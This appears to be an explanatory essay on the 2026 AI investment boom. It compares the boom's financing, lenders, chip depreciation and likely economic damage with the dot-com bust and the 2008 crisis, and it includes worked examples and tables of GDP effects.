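Authers' main evidence is the price of credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default. By late July, insuring Oracle's debt cost more than at any point during the 2008 crisis. Jitesh Kumar, a strategist at the bank Société Générale, calculated that these prices implied a chance of default above 16%. Kumar also found that five years earlier the average hyperscaler had been two thirds less likely to default than the average investment-grade company, and that it was now about 80% more likely. The hyperscalers' risk relative to other companies had risen more than fivefold, though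 Oracle pulls their average up.

The column also links the boom's cash problem to a change in the technology business. Netflix can add a subscriber at almost no cost, but every question to an AI model uses electricity, memory and computing power. The companies find it hard to spend less because they fear falling behind competitors more than they fear low returns. They also got used to borrowing cheaply after 2008 and can no longer do so. Investors had started to punish companies for burning cash, which Authers likens to 2008 rather than 1999.

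Authers calls a full repeat of 2008 hyperbole, but he uses that crisis as a guide to which risks to monitor. AI revenue has been spectacular and so far keeps lenders calm, but it has to keep growing. He thinks it's healthy that cautious lenders, rather than excited shareholders, now set the limits on spending.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. In 2008 Oracle was a very profitable software company with modest debts and little connection to mortgages. The price of its swaps shows how much riskier Oracle has become, but not that the financial system is in as much danger as it was in 2008. Worry about cash was also part of the dot-com bust. In March 2000, as the bubble was bursting, the magazine *Barron's* published a list of internet companies that were about to run out of money.

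More importantly, nearly all the evidence is about borrowers. Homeowners' defaults started the 2008 crisis, but it became a disaster because their lenders were weak.

### Katsenelson's combination of the two

Authers quotes Vitaliy Katsenelson, head of Investment Management Associates, who thinks the AI boom has elements of both 1999 and 2008. Katsenelson gives the full argument in investor.fm's *Today’s Market = 1999 Capex + 2008 Credit*.

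The boom resembles 1999 in its overbuilding. Katsenelson cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February that if he bought enough computing for $1 trillion of revenue and only $800 billion arrived, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Katsenelson considers Amodei cautious and expects less careful rivals to build more than customers will pay for. Some customers were already rationing their use of AI, and Chinese and open models offered comparable results at a fraction of the price.

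Overbuilding is so damaging because companies that have already spent the money will sell at any price above their running costs. Suppose an hour of computing costs $1 to supply, and the owner needs to charge $4 to pay back the cost of the data centre. If there is too much capacity, the owner will sell at $1.50 rather than leave the machines idle. Competitors do the same, so the price falls towards $1 and nobody recovers their investment. This is roughly what happened to the price of sending data over fibre-optic cable after 1999.

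The boom resembles 2008 in how companies pay for the buildings. Much of the debt sits in special-purpose vehicles, which sell it to pension funds and insurers. Katsenelson describes these vehicles as opaque and hard for regulators to value. Suppliers also guarantee their customers' loans. Katsenelson reported that Nvidia was in talks to guarantee about $250 billion of leases and debt for an OpenAI campus in Ohio. Nvidia later guaranteed up to $105 billion for an Ohio campus, probably the same one.

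Katsenelson cites *Private Credit's State Backstop*, a paper by Pranjal Drall and Andrew Granato, to show that taxpayers could bear some of the losses. Private-equity firms have bought life insurers and invested heavily in private credit through them. When an American life insurer fails, other insurers have to cover the shortfall, and in most states they can recover the cost through tax credits. Drall and Granato estimate that taxpayers ultimately bear about 86% of the cost. For a $1 billion shortfall, taxpayers would pay about $860 million without any legislature having voted for it.

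This is a good reason to worry about who pays, but the surviving insurers share the bill and recover it over time, whereas in 2008 banks had to find cash by the next morning. Katsenelson admits he has no idea how things will turn out, so he has spread his clients' money over more companies and limited their exposure to the financial sector.

### How the crash of 2000 stayed contained

The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Most of those who lost money had bought the shares with their own savings.

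Telecom companies were different because they had borrowed heavily to lay cable, and lenders lost a great deal when those companies failed. WorldCom's bankruptcy in July 2002 was the largest in American history up to then. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel had also lent customers money to buy their products, much as Nvidia now guarantees loans, and they lost both the loans and the sales.

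But the damage mostly stopped with those lenders. Suppose a pension fund lost $80 million on $100 million of a telecom company's ten-year bonds. It had not bought them with overnight loans, so no lender could force it to sell its other investments the next day. Banks also lost money on telecom loans, but those loans were a small part of their business, and American banks as a whole made record profits in 2002.

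### How mortgage losses became a run in 2008

Before 2008, banks bundled thousands of mortgages into securities and divided each bundle into slices. The riskiest slices took the first losses, so rating agencies judged the rest to be almost perfectly safe. Banks kept many of these securities and paid for them with loans they had to renew every day or every few weeks.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets, including $20 billion of mortgage securities. It funds its assets with $3 billion of capital and $97 billion of borrowing, of which $40 billion is overnight.

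1. The securities lose 10% of their value. The bank loses $2 billion and has $1 billion of capital left, so it can still pay everyone.
2. Its overnight lenders can't tell how bad its mortgages are. Refusing to renew a loan costs them little, so they all ask for their money back.
3. The bank has to sell $40 billion of assets at once and gets 5% less than they were worth. It loses another $2 billion and is now bankrupt.
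4. Other banks own the same kinds of assets and have to value them at the new, lower prices. Their lenders become nervous too.

The first loss was only 2% of the bank's assets, but short-term funding, opaque securities and thin capital made it fatal, and each made the other two worse. Lenders who could see the mortgages would have had less reason to run, and a bank with $10 billion of capital would have survived the sale. The investment bank Lehman Brothers, which failed on 15 September 2008, had roughly $30 of assets for every $1 of capital.

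### The AI boom against both crashes

| | 2000–2002 | 2008 | AI boom, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices against profits | Extreme; many companies had no profits | Banks looked cheap, on profits that did not last | Above normal, on fast-growing profits |
| Main borrowers | Telecom companies | Households and banks | Hyperscalers, developers and smaller cloud companies |
| Length of funding | Mostly years | Often days or weeks | Mostly years |
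| Collateral | Cables that last for decades | Houses | Buildings, and chips that last about four to six years |
| Banks | Small losses, adequate capital | Large losses, very little capital | Large exposure, capital near record highs |
| Visibility of losses | Fairly good, apart from accounting fraud | Very poor | Poor |

### Valuations and the "earnings bubble"

On price alone, the boom is less extreme than 1999. The Federal Reserve's November report found that the S&P 500's price relative to expected profits had fallen over the previous year because profit forecasts had risen, though it was still above its historical median, according to 樊志菁. Prices look worse when compared with companies' book value and with profits averaged over many years. In January 2026, the investor Jeremy Grantham and the historian Edward Chancellor found that the market had exceeded its current levels on these measures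 only in 1929, 1972, 1999–2000 and 2021.

Some of the newest companies also have valuations closer to those of the dot-com era. Elwes (2026), in *Twenty years on from the start of the financial crisis*, put both SpaceX and Anthropic at over $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, Anthropic would be valued at about 29 times its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. That is a very high price, but Anthropic is a real business, so Elwes goes too far in calling such values a fantasy unconnected to sales.

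A low price relative to profits is reassuring only if the profits last. If a temporary shortage has inflated a chip maker's profits and they later fall by 60%, investors who paid 20 times the inflated profits will have paid 50 times the reduced ones.

Peter Oppenheimer of Goldman Sachs wrote on 3 August that technology might have an "earnings bubble" even though it didn't appear to have a valuation bubble. Peter Berezin of BCA Research agrees, and says such bubbles have tended to form in boom-and-bust industries, such as banking before 2008. Bank shares looked cheap then because the lending boom had inflated profits. The modest valuations that Authers counts as a difference from 1999 are therefore consistent with a bubble like the one before 2008.

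### Ray Dalio, 1929 and 2000

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Ray Dalio on the AI bubble nearing 1929, 2000 levels*, reported on 4 August that Ray Dalio, who founded the hedge fund Bridgewater, saw "classic signs" of a bubble like those of 1929 and 2000. Dalio also agreed with Grantham that it was the biggest in American history.

Dalio's argument depends on the difference between wealth and money. If a company sells 5% of its shares for $50 million, the company is valued at $1 billion and its founder may become a billionaire, but nobody has paid $1 billion. The owners can spend that wealth only by selling their shares, and if they all need cash at the same time, the price collapses.

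Borrowing makes a burst bubble more damaging, because investors still have to repay their loans after prices fall. Many Americans had bought shares on credit before the crash of 1929, so falling prices forced them to sell and exposed their lenders to losses.

That makes 1929 a useful middle case between 1999 and 2008. If enough investors borrowed to buy shares, a share bubble can hurt lenders even if they never financed mortgages or data centres. South Korea's leveraged funds and the collapse of Situational Awareness were small examples. The Federal Reserve also found that hedge funds' leverage was the highest since its records began in 2013, and was concentrated in a few funds.

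Dalio said rising interest rates and a flood of new shares usually trigger the end of a bubble. Both came that autumn, when government bond yields passed 5% and Anthropic made its record share sale. AI shares then fell sharply, but the S&P 500 had recovered much of its loss by early December. So far, these events support Dalio's account of what makes prices fall, but not the comparison with 1929.

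### Who borrowed, and for how long

Most of the biggest AI borrowers are far stronger than the telecom companies of 1999. The Federal Reserve found that investment in data centres might soon outpace the telecom boom of the 1990s, but the hyperscalers had enough cash to borrow little until 2026. American households, whose defaults started the 2008 crisis, are also in better shape than they were then. Their debt is below its historical median as a share of GDP, and most homeowners have substantial equity in their homes.

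The weaker borrowers look more like telecom companies. *Progress and peril* (2026), a chapter of the annual report of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, adds to this group the engineering and construction firms that build data centres. These firms have comparatively weak finances and would lose work as soon as the hyperscalers cut back. The large companies may also have to absorb smaller companies' losses, according to EconoTimes's report on the Federal Reserve's findings, so they carry more risk than their accounts suggest.

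The comparison with 2008 is weakest on the length of the loans. Most of the bonds that hyperscalers sold in 2025 run for more than five years, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). A bondholder who loses faith in a data centre can sell the bond at a lower price but can't demand early repayment, so the borrower has trouble only when it needs a new loan.

Some of the links to banks are more direct. A BIS note quoted in Insurance Journal's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026) warns that banks provide credit lines to the special-purpose vehicles. A vehicle that can't renew its other loans may turn to the bank for cash at a bad time.

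Private-credit funds that sell to ordinary savers have a similar weakness, because their loans last for years but their investors expect to withdraw sooner. By June 2026 so many investors had asked for their money back that some funds had sold assets to pay them, though their contracts did not require it. Most such funds can limit withdrawals. If investors want $2 billion back from a $10 billion fund that pays out $500 million a quarter, repaying them takes a year. The fund therefore doesn't have to sell $2 billion of loans in a day, as a bank facing a run might.

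### Collateral that wears out

In one respect, lenders financing AI have worse collateral than mortgage lenders had. American house prices fell by about a quarter over several years after 2006 and later recovered. AI chips lose value every year even if the boom continues.

Suppose a company borrows $70 against a $100 data centre, made up of $60 of chips that last five years and $40 of buildings and power equipment that last 20. After three years the chips are worth $24 and the rest $34, for a total of $58. If the company has paid only interest, it still owes $70, which is $12 more than the data centre is worth, even without a crash. A mortgage lender who had lent $70 against a $100 house would still have $100 of collateral if house prices had stayed level.

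Lenders know this and can ask for faster repayment. In 2008 the danger came from a fall in house prices that lenders had thought almost impossible, whereas everyone expects chips to age. A glut could still make chips lose value much faster than the loan contracts allow for, because the buyers would mostly be other AI companies with too many chips of their own.

The BIS also warns that some borrowers may have pledged the same asset to more than one lender. If two lenders each think they can seize the same $60 of chips, both have far less protection than they believe.

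### Banks and private credit

Even if the largest American banks lost 10% of their nearly $1 trillion of exposure, the loss of nearly $100 billion would be less than five months of profit for all American banks at their 2024 rate. The Federal Reserve judged the banking system sound, with capital near record highs. It also tests every year whether the largest banks could survive a severe recession.

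The banks, though, still have large unrealised losses on bonds and fixed-rate loans, which lose value when interest rates rise. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 after similar losses frightened its depositors. Higher rates would hurt AI borrowers and shrink the banks' cushion against losses at the same time. A repeat is less likely now because fewer banks depend on the kind of deposits that customers rushed to withdraw in 2023.

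Private credit connects banks to riskier borrowers. The Bank for International Settlements found that direct-lending funds, the largest part of that market, quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. It calls banks' exposure to private-credit funds "growing and opaque", and notes that banks and funds are also linked through insurers. The International Monetary Fund estimated that banks had lent $497 billion to private equity and private credit by mid-2025. Continuum Economics, a research firm, considers that too little to be a major problem for the world's banks.

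European banks seem less exposed. Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Stress in global private credit markets*, found that financial institutions in the euro area had little direct exposure to private credit. In November, the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) similarly said that a fall in the value of AI assets would not materially hurt banks by itself, but that losses could still reach them through funds and insurers.

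These findings support Russell Napier's remark about sound banks, but they depend on what supervisors can see, and supervisors see exposure through funds least clearly.

### Who could find the losses?

The AI boom is most like 2008 in how hard it is to see who holds the risk. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve warned in November that opaque financing can make a sell-off worse "as it is hard to know where risk resides", according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". This uncertainty makes lenders pull back from healthy borrowers as well as weak ones, because they can't tell them apart.

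The risk is at least widely recognized. In September and October the New York Federal Reserve asked 23 people at banks, funds and advisory firms what might destabilize the financial system, and 87% named AI, up from 50% in the spring. Before 2008, much of the danger lay in securities that almost everyone thought safe. The nearest equivalent in 2026 is probably a bond backed by a hyperscaler's lease, which investors buy because they trust the hyperscaler to pay its rent. A surprise with these bonds, such as a large company finding a way out of its leases, would do more harm than the failure of a company that investors already distrust.

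### The case against a repeat of 2008

The best argument against a repeat is that the funds now making the riskier loans are funded much more by their investors' own money than the banks of 2008 were. A business development company, a fund that lends to smaller firms, can legally borrow up to $2 for every $1 its shareholders put in. Even at that limit, its loans would have to lose a third of their value before its lenders lost anything, whereas the bank in the earlier example failed after a 4% loss.

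If such a fund has 15% of its money in technology loans and loses 40% of that, its whole portfolio falls by 6%, which its shareholders can absorb. *AI disruption in private credit* (2026), a BIS bulletin, also concludes that low leverage and secured lending may limit the spread of losses from these funds. However, the bulletin covers their $115 billion of loans to software companies, not lending to data centres. The software loans could go bad if AI succeeds and takes those companies' customers, so private-credit funds could lose money whether AI succeeds or fails.

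November's fall in AI shares was a partial test of whether losses would spread to other markets. Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a week, and the Bank of England found that spillovers were limited, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). But the losses were on shares, few large borrowers had defaulted, and prices soon partly recovered. The Bank of England thinks that in a worse shock, investors with losses on AI shares might also have to sell government bonds.

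Elwes argues that conditions look even more worrying than in 2006, citing inflated AI valuations, two wars and doubts about who would lead a rescue. These would make a crisis harder to manage, but they are different from the short-term funding and thin capital that turned losses into a run in 2008.

BIS publications differ on how serious the danger is. In January 2026, *Financing the AI boom* described the risks to financial stability as "moderate". In June, the annual report warned that a sudden repricing of risk could be "similarly disruptive" to 2008 or to the market panic of March 2020. Such a disruption wouldn't require a run on the banks. When a company's shares fall, lenders see a smaller cushion between its assets and its debts, so they charge more or refuse to lend. If they did this to many companies at once, investment could freeze across the economy even if every large bank stayed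 solvent.

The evidence on banks supports the January judgement, but strong banks would only partly prevent the danger described in the June warning. A bust would therefore probably begin like the telecom crash, with falling computing prices and failures among the weaker builders. Because some of the financing is opaque, fear could spread further than it did in 2000, but lenders with years left on their loans would have much less reason to pull out than lenders did in 2008.

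## How much damage could a bust do to the economy?

A bust would hurt the wider economy if companies stopped ordering new data centres and people whose shares had fallen spent less. The $7 trillion is a poor measure of that harm because it is a worldwide total spread over six years, and if an existing data centre turns out to be worth less than it cost, its owners and lenders bear the loss. If American spending on data centres halved and AI-related shares fell by 30%, the United States would produce about 1% less in a year than it otherwise would have. That would be a clear slowdown, but probably not a recession. A crash across the whole stock market could cause a recession, as could lenders lending less to healthy companies.

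Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, says that people who say AI is keeping the country out of recession could be referring to either investment or share wealth. A fall in either would hurt the economy even if no borrower defaulted.

### If companies stop building

Gross domestic product (GDP) counts what a country produces, so the damage from a bust depends partly on where the equipment is made. Suppose an American company buys a $100 server made in Taiwan. Statisticians add $100 to investment and subtract $100 for imports, so neither buying the server nor canceling the order changes American GDP. But if the company cancels $100 of concrete and electricians' work in Ohio, GDP falls by nearly $100.

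Furman assumes that imports make up about 90% of spending on computers, 80% on communications equipment and 10% on construction, which comes to 75% overall, and thinks the true share could be higher. Monroe (2026), in *AI-related inputs drove U.S. businesses' import growth in 2025*, found that AI-related goods accounted for most of the recent growth in American businesses' imported inputs, and that shifting tariffs had not yet changed where businesses buy them.

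A rough estimate of the damage needs four assumptions:

- Companies spend $840 billion a year on American data centres and their equipment, which is Furman's figure.
- That spending halves.
- Imports account for 75% of the lost spending.
- The American economy produces $31.5 trillion a year.

Halving the spending would remove $420 billion of orders, but only $105 billion of that is American output, or 0.33% of GDP. Without adjusting for imports, the loss would look like 1.3% of GDP. The table shows how the result changes with the size of the cut and the import share.

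| Fall in data-centre spending | GDP loss if 60% is imports | If 75% is imports | If 90% is imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.27% | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| Half | 0.53% | 0.33% | 0.13% |
| All of it | 1.07% | 0.67% | 0.27% |

In a bust, companies such as Microsoft would probably cut chip orders first, because they can slow them fairly quickly. Most of that money goes abroad, so those cuts would do little harm to American output. Later cuts to construction would do far more damage per dollar.

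These figures also leave out knock-on effects. Electricians who lose work spend less in shops and restaurants. If each dollar of lost output led to the loss of another 50 cents this way, the 0.33% would become 0.5%. Lower interest rates would reduce the loss by encouraging other kinds of investment.

### Furman's estimate of the boom

Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what the economy would have looked like without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, investment in data centres exceeded its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3% of GDP, but imported equipment accounted for about one percentage point of that. In the model, the extra investment raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. Together with the rise in share prices, it raised GDP by 0.6% and lowered unemployment by 0.3 points.

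Interest rates also kept the figure small. The economy was already close to full employment, so data-centre builders had to compete for workers. In the model, the Federal Reserve responds to the extra demand by raising rates, which discourages housing and other investment. Construction outside data centres and power did shrink. Adjusted for costs, spending on other non-residential buildings fell 13% in a year, and spending on factories fell 22%. Some of this building might return after an AI bust, but lower interest rates alone may not revive factory construction, which had earlier risen partly because of government support for chip plants.

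Furman's own earlier figure seems to suggest a much bigger effect. He calculated that without data centres and information-processing technology, the American economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The BIS cites some estimates that AI investment added about a percentage point to growth in all of 2025. If AI really were responsible for nearly all growth, a bust would almost automatically stop the economy from growing.

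The 0.1% figure came from taking technology investment out of the growth figures without also removing the imports that came with it or accounting for other uses of the workers and money. The 2026 estimate accounts for both, so it is the better guide to the effects of a reversal in that investment.

Furman calculates that if the data-centre boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter point lower in the year after. An economy that would have grown 2% in the first year would instead grow about 1.5%, well short of a recession.

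That result depends on the assumption that a bust would be the boom in reverse, only faster. Companies and households may react more strongly to losses than they did to gains. A manager who hired one extra person because sales were good might freeze all hiring when share prices crash, even if the company's sales have not yet fallen. Furman also left out any productivity gains, which businesses could keep for as long as they can afford to use AI.

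A later bust would do more harm because there would be more spending to lose. In Furman's model, if data-centre investment keeps growing by another 0.5% of GDP each year, the building boom alone would raise GDP by 0.7% by the end of 2028, more than twice its effect in 2026. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* puts Van Nieuwerburgh's projected build-out at an average of 3.63% of GDP a year until 2032. Halving that spending would directly reduce GDP by 0.45%, if 75% of the spending still went on imports.

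### If share wealth disappears

People spend more when their shares rise and less when they fall, but their spending changes much less than their wealth. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites a study by Bigot and Espic, published by the French central bank, which estimated that Americans spend about 2.7 cents less for each dollar of share wealth they lose. At that rate, someone whose pension fund falls by $10,000 would spend about $270 less, and each trillion dollars of lost share wealth would reduce national spending by about $27 billion, or a little under 0.1% of GDP.

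Suppose American households own $50 trillion of shares (a round number for the example), including those in pension and investment funds, and half of that is in companies whose value depends on AI. A 30% fall in the AI half would destroy $7.5 trillion of wealth, and households would spend about $200 billion less, or 0.64% of GDP. The drop in spending would be 0.5% of GDP if AI-related companies made up 38% of the shares, and 0.8% if they made up 62%.

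Econbrowser works through a smaller case, in which the stock market loses $3 trillion. If people spend 2.7 cents less for each dollar lost, that reduces consumer spending by $81 billion. Consumer spending had grown 2.5% in the year to September, so it and GDP would keep growing, but more slowly. The post leaves its forecast open, however, because a disorderly fall would also create uncertainty, which makes people and companies spend less.

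The same research suggests that Furman's estimate for the stock boom may be low. Bigot and Espic attribute about half of the 2% growth in consumption in 2025 to rising share wealth. Consumer spending is roughly two thirds of American output, so share gains would have added about 0.7% to GDP that year. In Furman's model, the AI stock boom adds about 0.3% over its whole course. The two estimates should differ somewhat, because Bigot and Espic's covers all shares and Furman's allows for higher interest rates. Still, the stock market is the part of Furman's estimate most likely to be wrong, and he also sees the main risk there.

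The BIS annual report found that the value of Americans' shares had more than doubled relative to their income since 2010. A 30% fall in the market would therefore cost households more than twice as much, relative to their income, as it would have in 2010.

### A moderate bust and a severe one

The effects of lower investment and lower share wealth can be added together. The moderate case below uses the assumptions already given. In the severe case, companies stop building data centres, AI-related shares halve, and other shares fall 20%.

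| | Moderate bust | Severe bust |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in data-centre spending | 50% | 100% |
| American output lost directly | $105bn | $210bn |
| Fall in AI-related shares | 30% | 50% |
| Fall in other shares | None | 20% |
| Share wealth lost | $7.5tn | $17.5tn |
| Household spending lost | about $200bn | about $470bn |
| Total | about $310bn, or 1.0% of GDP | about $680bn, or 2.2% of GDP |

A loss of 1% spread over two years would take about half a percentage point off growth each year, close to Furman's estimate for the first year. A loss of 2.2% within a year would wipe out ordinary growth and cause a recession. But a loss that large would require an unusually complete collapse, because companies would still have to honour leases and finish half-built buildings. The totals are slightly too high in one respect, because some of the spending households cut would have gone to imports.

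As a rough comparison, the dot-com crash erased share value equal to about half of annual US output at the time. The severe case would erase slightly more relative to output, at 56%, and the moderate case would erase 24%. The recession after the dot-com crash was mild, so even the severe case need not resemble 2008 if lenders can withstand the losses.

The research firm Capital Economics expects something near the moderate case. It thinks a retreat in AI investment would slow American growth but probably not cause a recession, as long as demand for AI services stays firm, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). The firm points out that projects take a long time to complete, which should make the fall in spending gradual, and that technology companies have done little hiring. But if customers stopped wanting AI, companies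 would have less reason to finish the data centres they had begun.

### The Treasury draft

US Treasury analysts reached a similar conclusion about growth but were more worried about the financial system. NOTUS's *Treasury Has an Internal Report Warning About the Dangers of an AI Bubble* describes a draft that career staff wrote for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh and financial regulators. By early July 2026, the draft had been complete for weeks and was waiting for approval.

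The analysts concluded that a bust would be less of an immediate crash than the dot-com bust, because many of the leading AI companies are mature and profitable, with stronger finances. In a bust, they expected companies to cut back, investors to lose confidence and the economy to grow more slowly. This outlook is milder than the high-risk warning RIA Novosti attached to the Journal's article.

However, the analysts found that AI companies are more deeply embedded in the economy than the dot-com companies were. They said a bust would hurt stock markets, private credit, data-centre lenders, cloud companies, chip makers and utilities, among others. They noted that fewer small investors were backing AI than had backed dot-com companies, so a long slump would fall more heavily on the large institutions that financial stability depends on. Households would still be affected, because many own AI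 shares through pension and investment funds.

NOTUS's account of the draft includes no estimate of lost output, so the draft's warning is hard to compare directly with Furman's. A Treasury spokesperson called the findings unvetted and said they did not represent the department's views. Officially, the Treasury expects AI to be "a key driver of America's new Golden Age".

### What happened after earlier booms

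*Financing the AI boom*, the January bulletin from the BIS, compared AI with six earlier investment booms:

| Boom | Years |
|---|---|
| American oil | 1974–81 |
| Japanese commercial property | 1984–91 |
| American information technology | 1994–2000 |
| American oil | 2003–14 |
| Canadian oil | 2004–12 |
| Australian mining | 2005–12 |

In the year after a boom ended, economic growth was on average more than one percentage point lower than during the boom. The largest slowdown followed the dot-com boom, even though that boom was small relative to the economy. There was also little evidence that the booms, including those based on new technology, led to faster growth over the following five years.

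An average from six cases is only a rough guide, and other things changed when these booms ended. The American oil boom of the 1970s, for example, ended as very high interest rates were pushing the country into a recession. The comparison also measures a slow year against unusually good ones, so some slowdown was likely in any case. But the comparison suggests that Furman's half-point estimate may be too low, especially because the dot-com boom ended with a stock-market crash. According to the bulletin, an AI bust accompanied by a crash could do more damage than past booms suggest.

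The AI boom has also grown since the bulletin measured it. The bulletin found that data centres and technology factories accounted for about 1% of American GDP by mid-2025, half the size of the rise in technology investment during the dot-com boom. Furman uses a different measure, spending above trend, which was on course to reach 1.6% of GDP by the end of 2026. The Japanese and Australian booms were more than five times the bulletin's figure for AI.

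By June the BIS was using more alarming comparisons. According to Fortune (2026), the bank's annual report likened AI to the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway bubble of the 1840s and the dot-com boom, each of which ended in a recession. These booms are famous because they ended badly, so they are weak evidence of how often investment booms end that way. The January sample is more useful because it includes booms that ended without a national slump, such as the American oil boom that ended in 2014.

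### Damage outside the United States

Imports would limit the damage to American GDP because much of the loss would fall on other countries. If American data-centre spending halved, foreign suppliers would lose about $315 billion of orders a year, three times the direct loss of American output. World output would fall by the full $420 billion, or nearly 0.4%, because the world as a whole has no imports.

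Neil Shearing of Capital Economics expects a bust to affect equipment-making economies such as Taiwan and South Korea more than the United States. Cancelled chip orders would probably harm South Korea's economy more than the crash in its share prices did.

Lower prices could hurt these countries even if their factories stayed busy. If South Korea sells the same number of memory chips at half the price, it can afford fewer imports. Economists call the price of a country's exports relative to its imports its terms of trade. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the global economy*, found that the AI boom had large effects on terms of trade and share wealth, and that these effects varied by country. A bust would therefore probably hurt chip exporters through falling incomes, and the United States more through falling share prices.

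### What a bust would leave behind

Investors' losses need not be a complete waste. After the railway and telecom busts, people kept using the tracks and cables for decades, often at lower prices than the original investors had hoped to charge. An article from Duke University argues that AI infrastructure could likewise support later technology even if the speculation proves excessive, and that technology companies' investments in clean power would probably outlast a downturn.

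This is a good argument for the power supply, grid connections and buildings, but a weaker one for the chips. Take the earlier example of a $100 data centre, with $60 of chips that last five years and $40 of longer-lived buildings and power equipment, and compare it with a $100 fibre-optic network that lasts 25 years. If neither receives new investment, their remaining values are:

| Years after the bust | Data centre | Fibre-optic network |
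|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 |
| 3 | $58 | $88 |
| 5 | $30 | $80 |
| 10 | $20 | $60 |

After five years, the data centre has lost most of its value and can't do any computing without new chips. Its owner still has a building with power and cooling, which would make starting again much cheaper. But a site far from other customers may have little use if nobody wants to run AI there.

Owners might keep old chips in use longer after a bust than during a boom, because they would have less money to replace them. They could also rent the chips out very cheaply, which would help universities and small companies that can't afford computing at 2026 prices. But newer chips do more work for the same electricity, so an old chip can become too expensive to run even while it still works.

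Some of what companies have paid for doesn't wear out. A trained AI model is a file that anyone with the right to use it can copy and run on newer chips, and researchers keep what they have learned about training it. McKinsey's $7 trillion leaves out most of that research spending, so the equipment it counts won't last as long as the AI boom's results as a whole.

The short life of chips could also help the industry recover. *The AI investment race is building its own bust, BIS paper warns* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a model in which competition leads companies to build about 50% more than would be efficient. Suppose companies have 150 units of computing where 100 would be enough, and a fifth of the chips wear out each year. After two years only 90 units remain, and companies have to start buying again even if demand has not grown. In practice it would take longer, since most of the chips would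 be fairly new when the bust came. Still, a glut of chips would shrink much sooner than a glut of fibre-optic cable, which could last for many years, and orders to chip factories could recover as it shrank.
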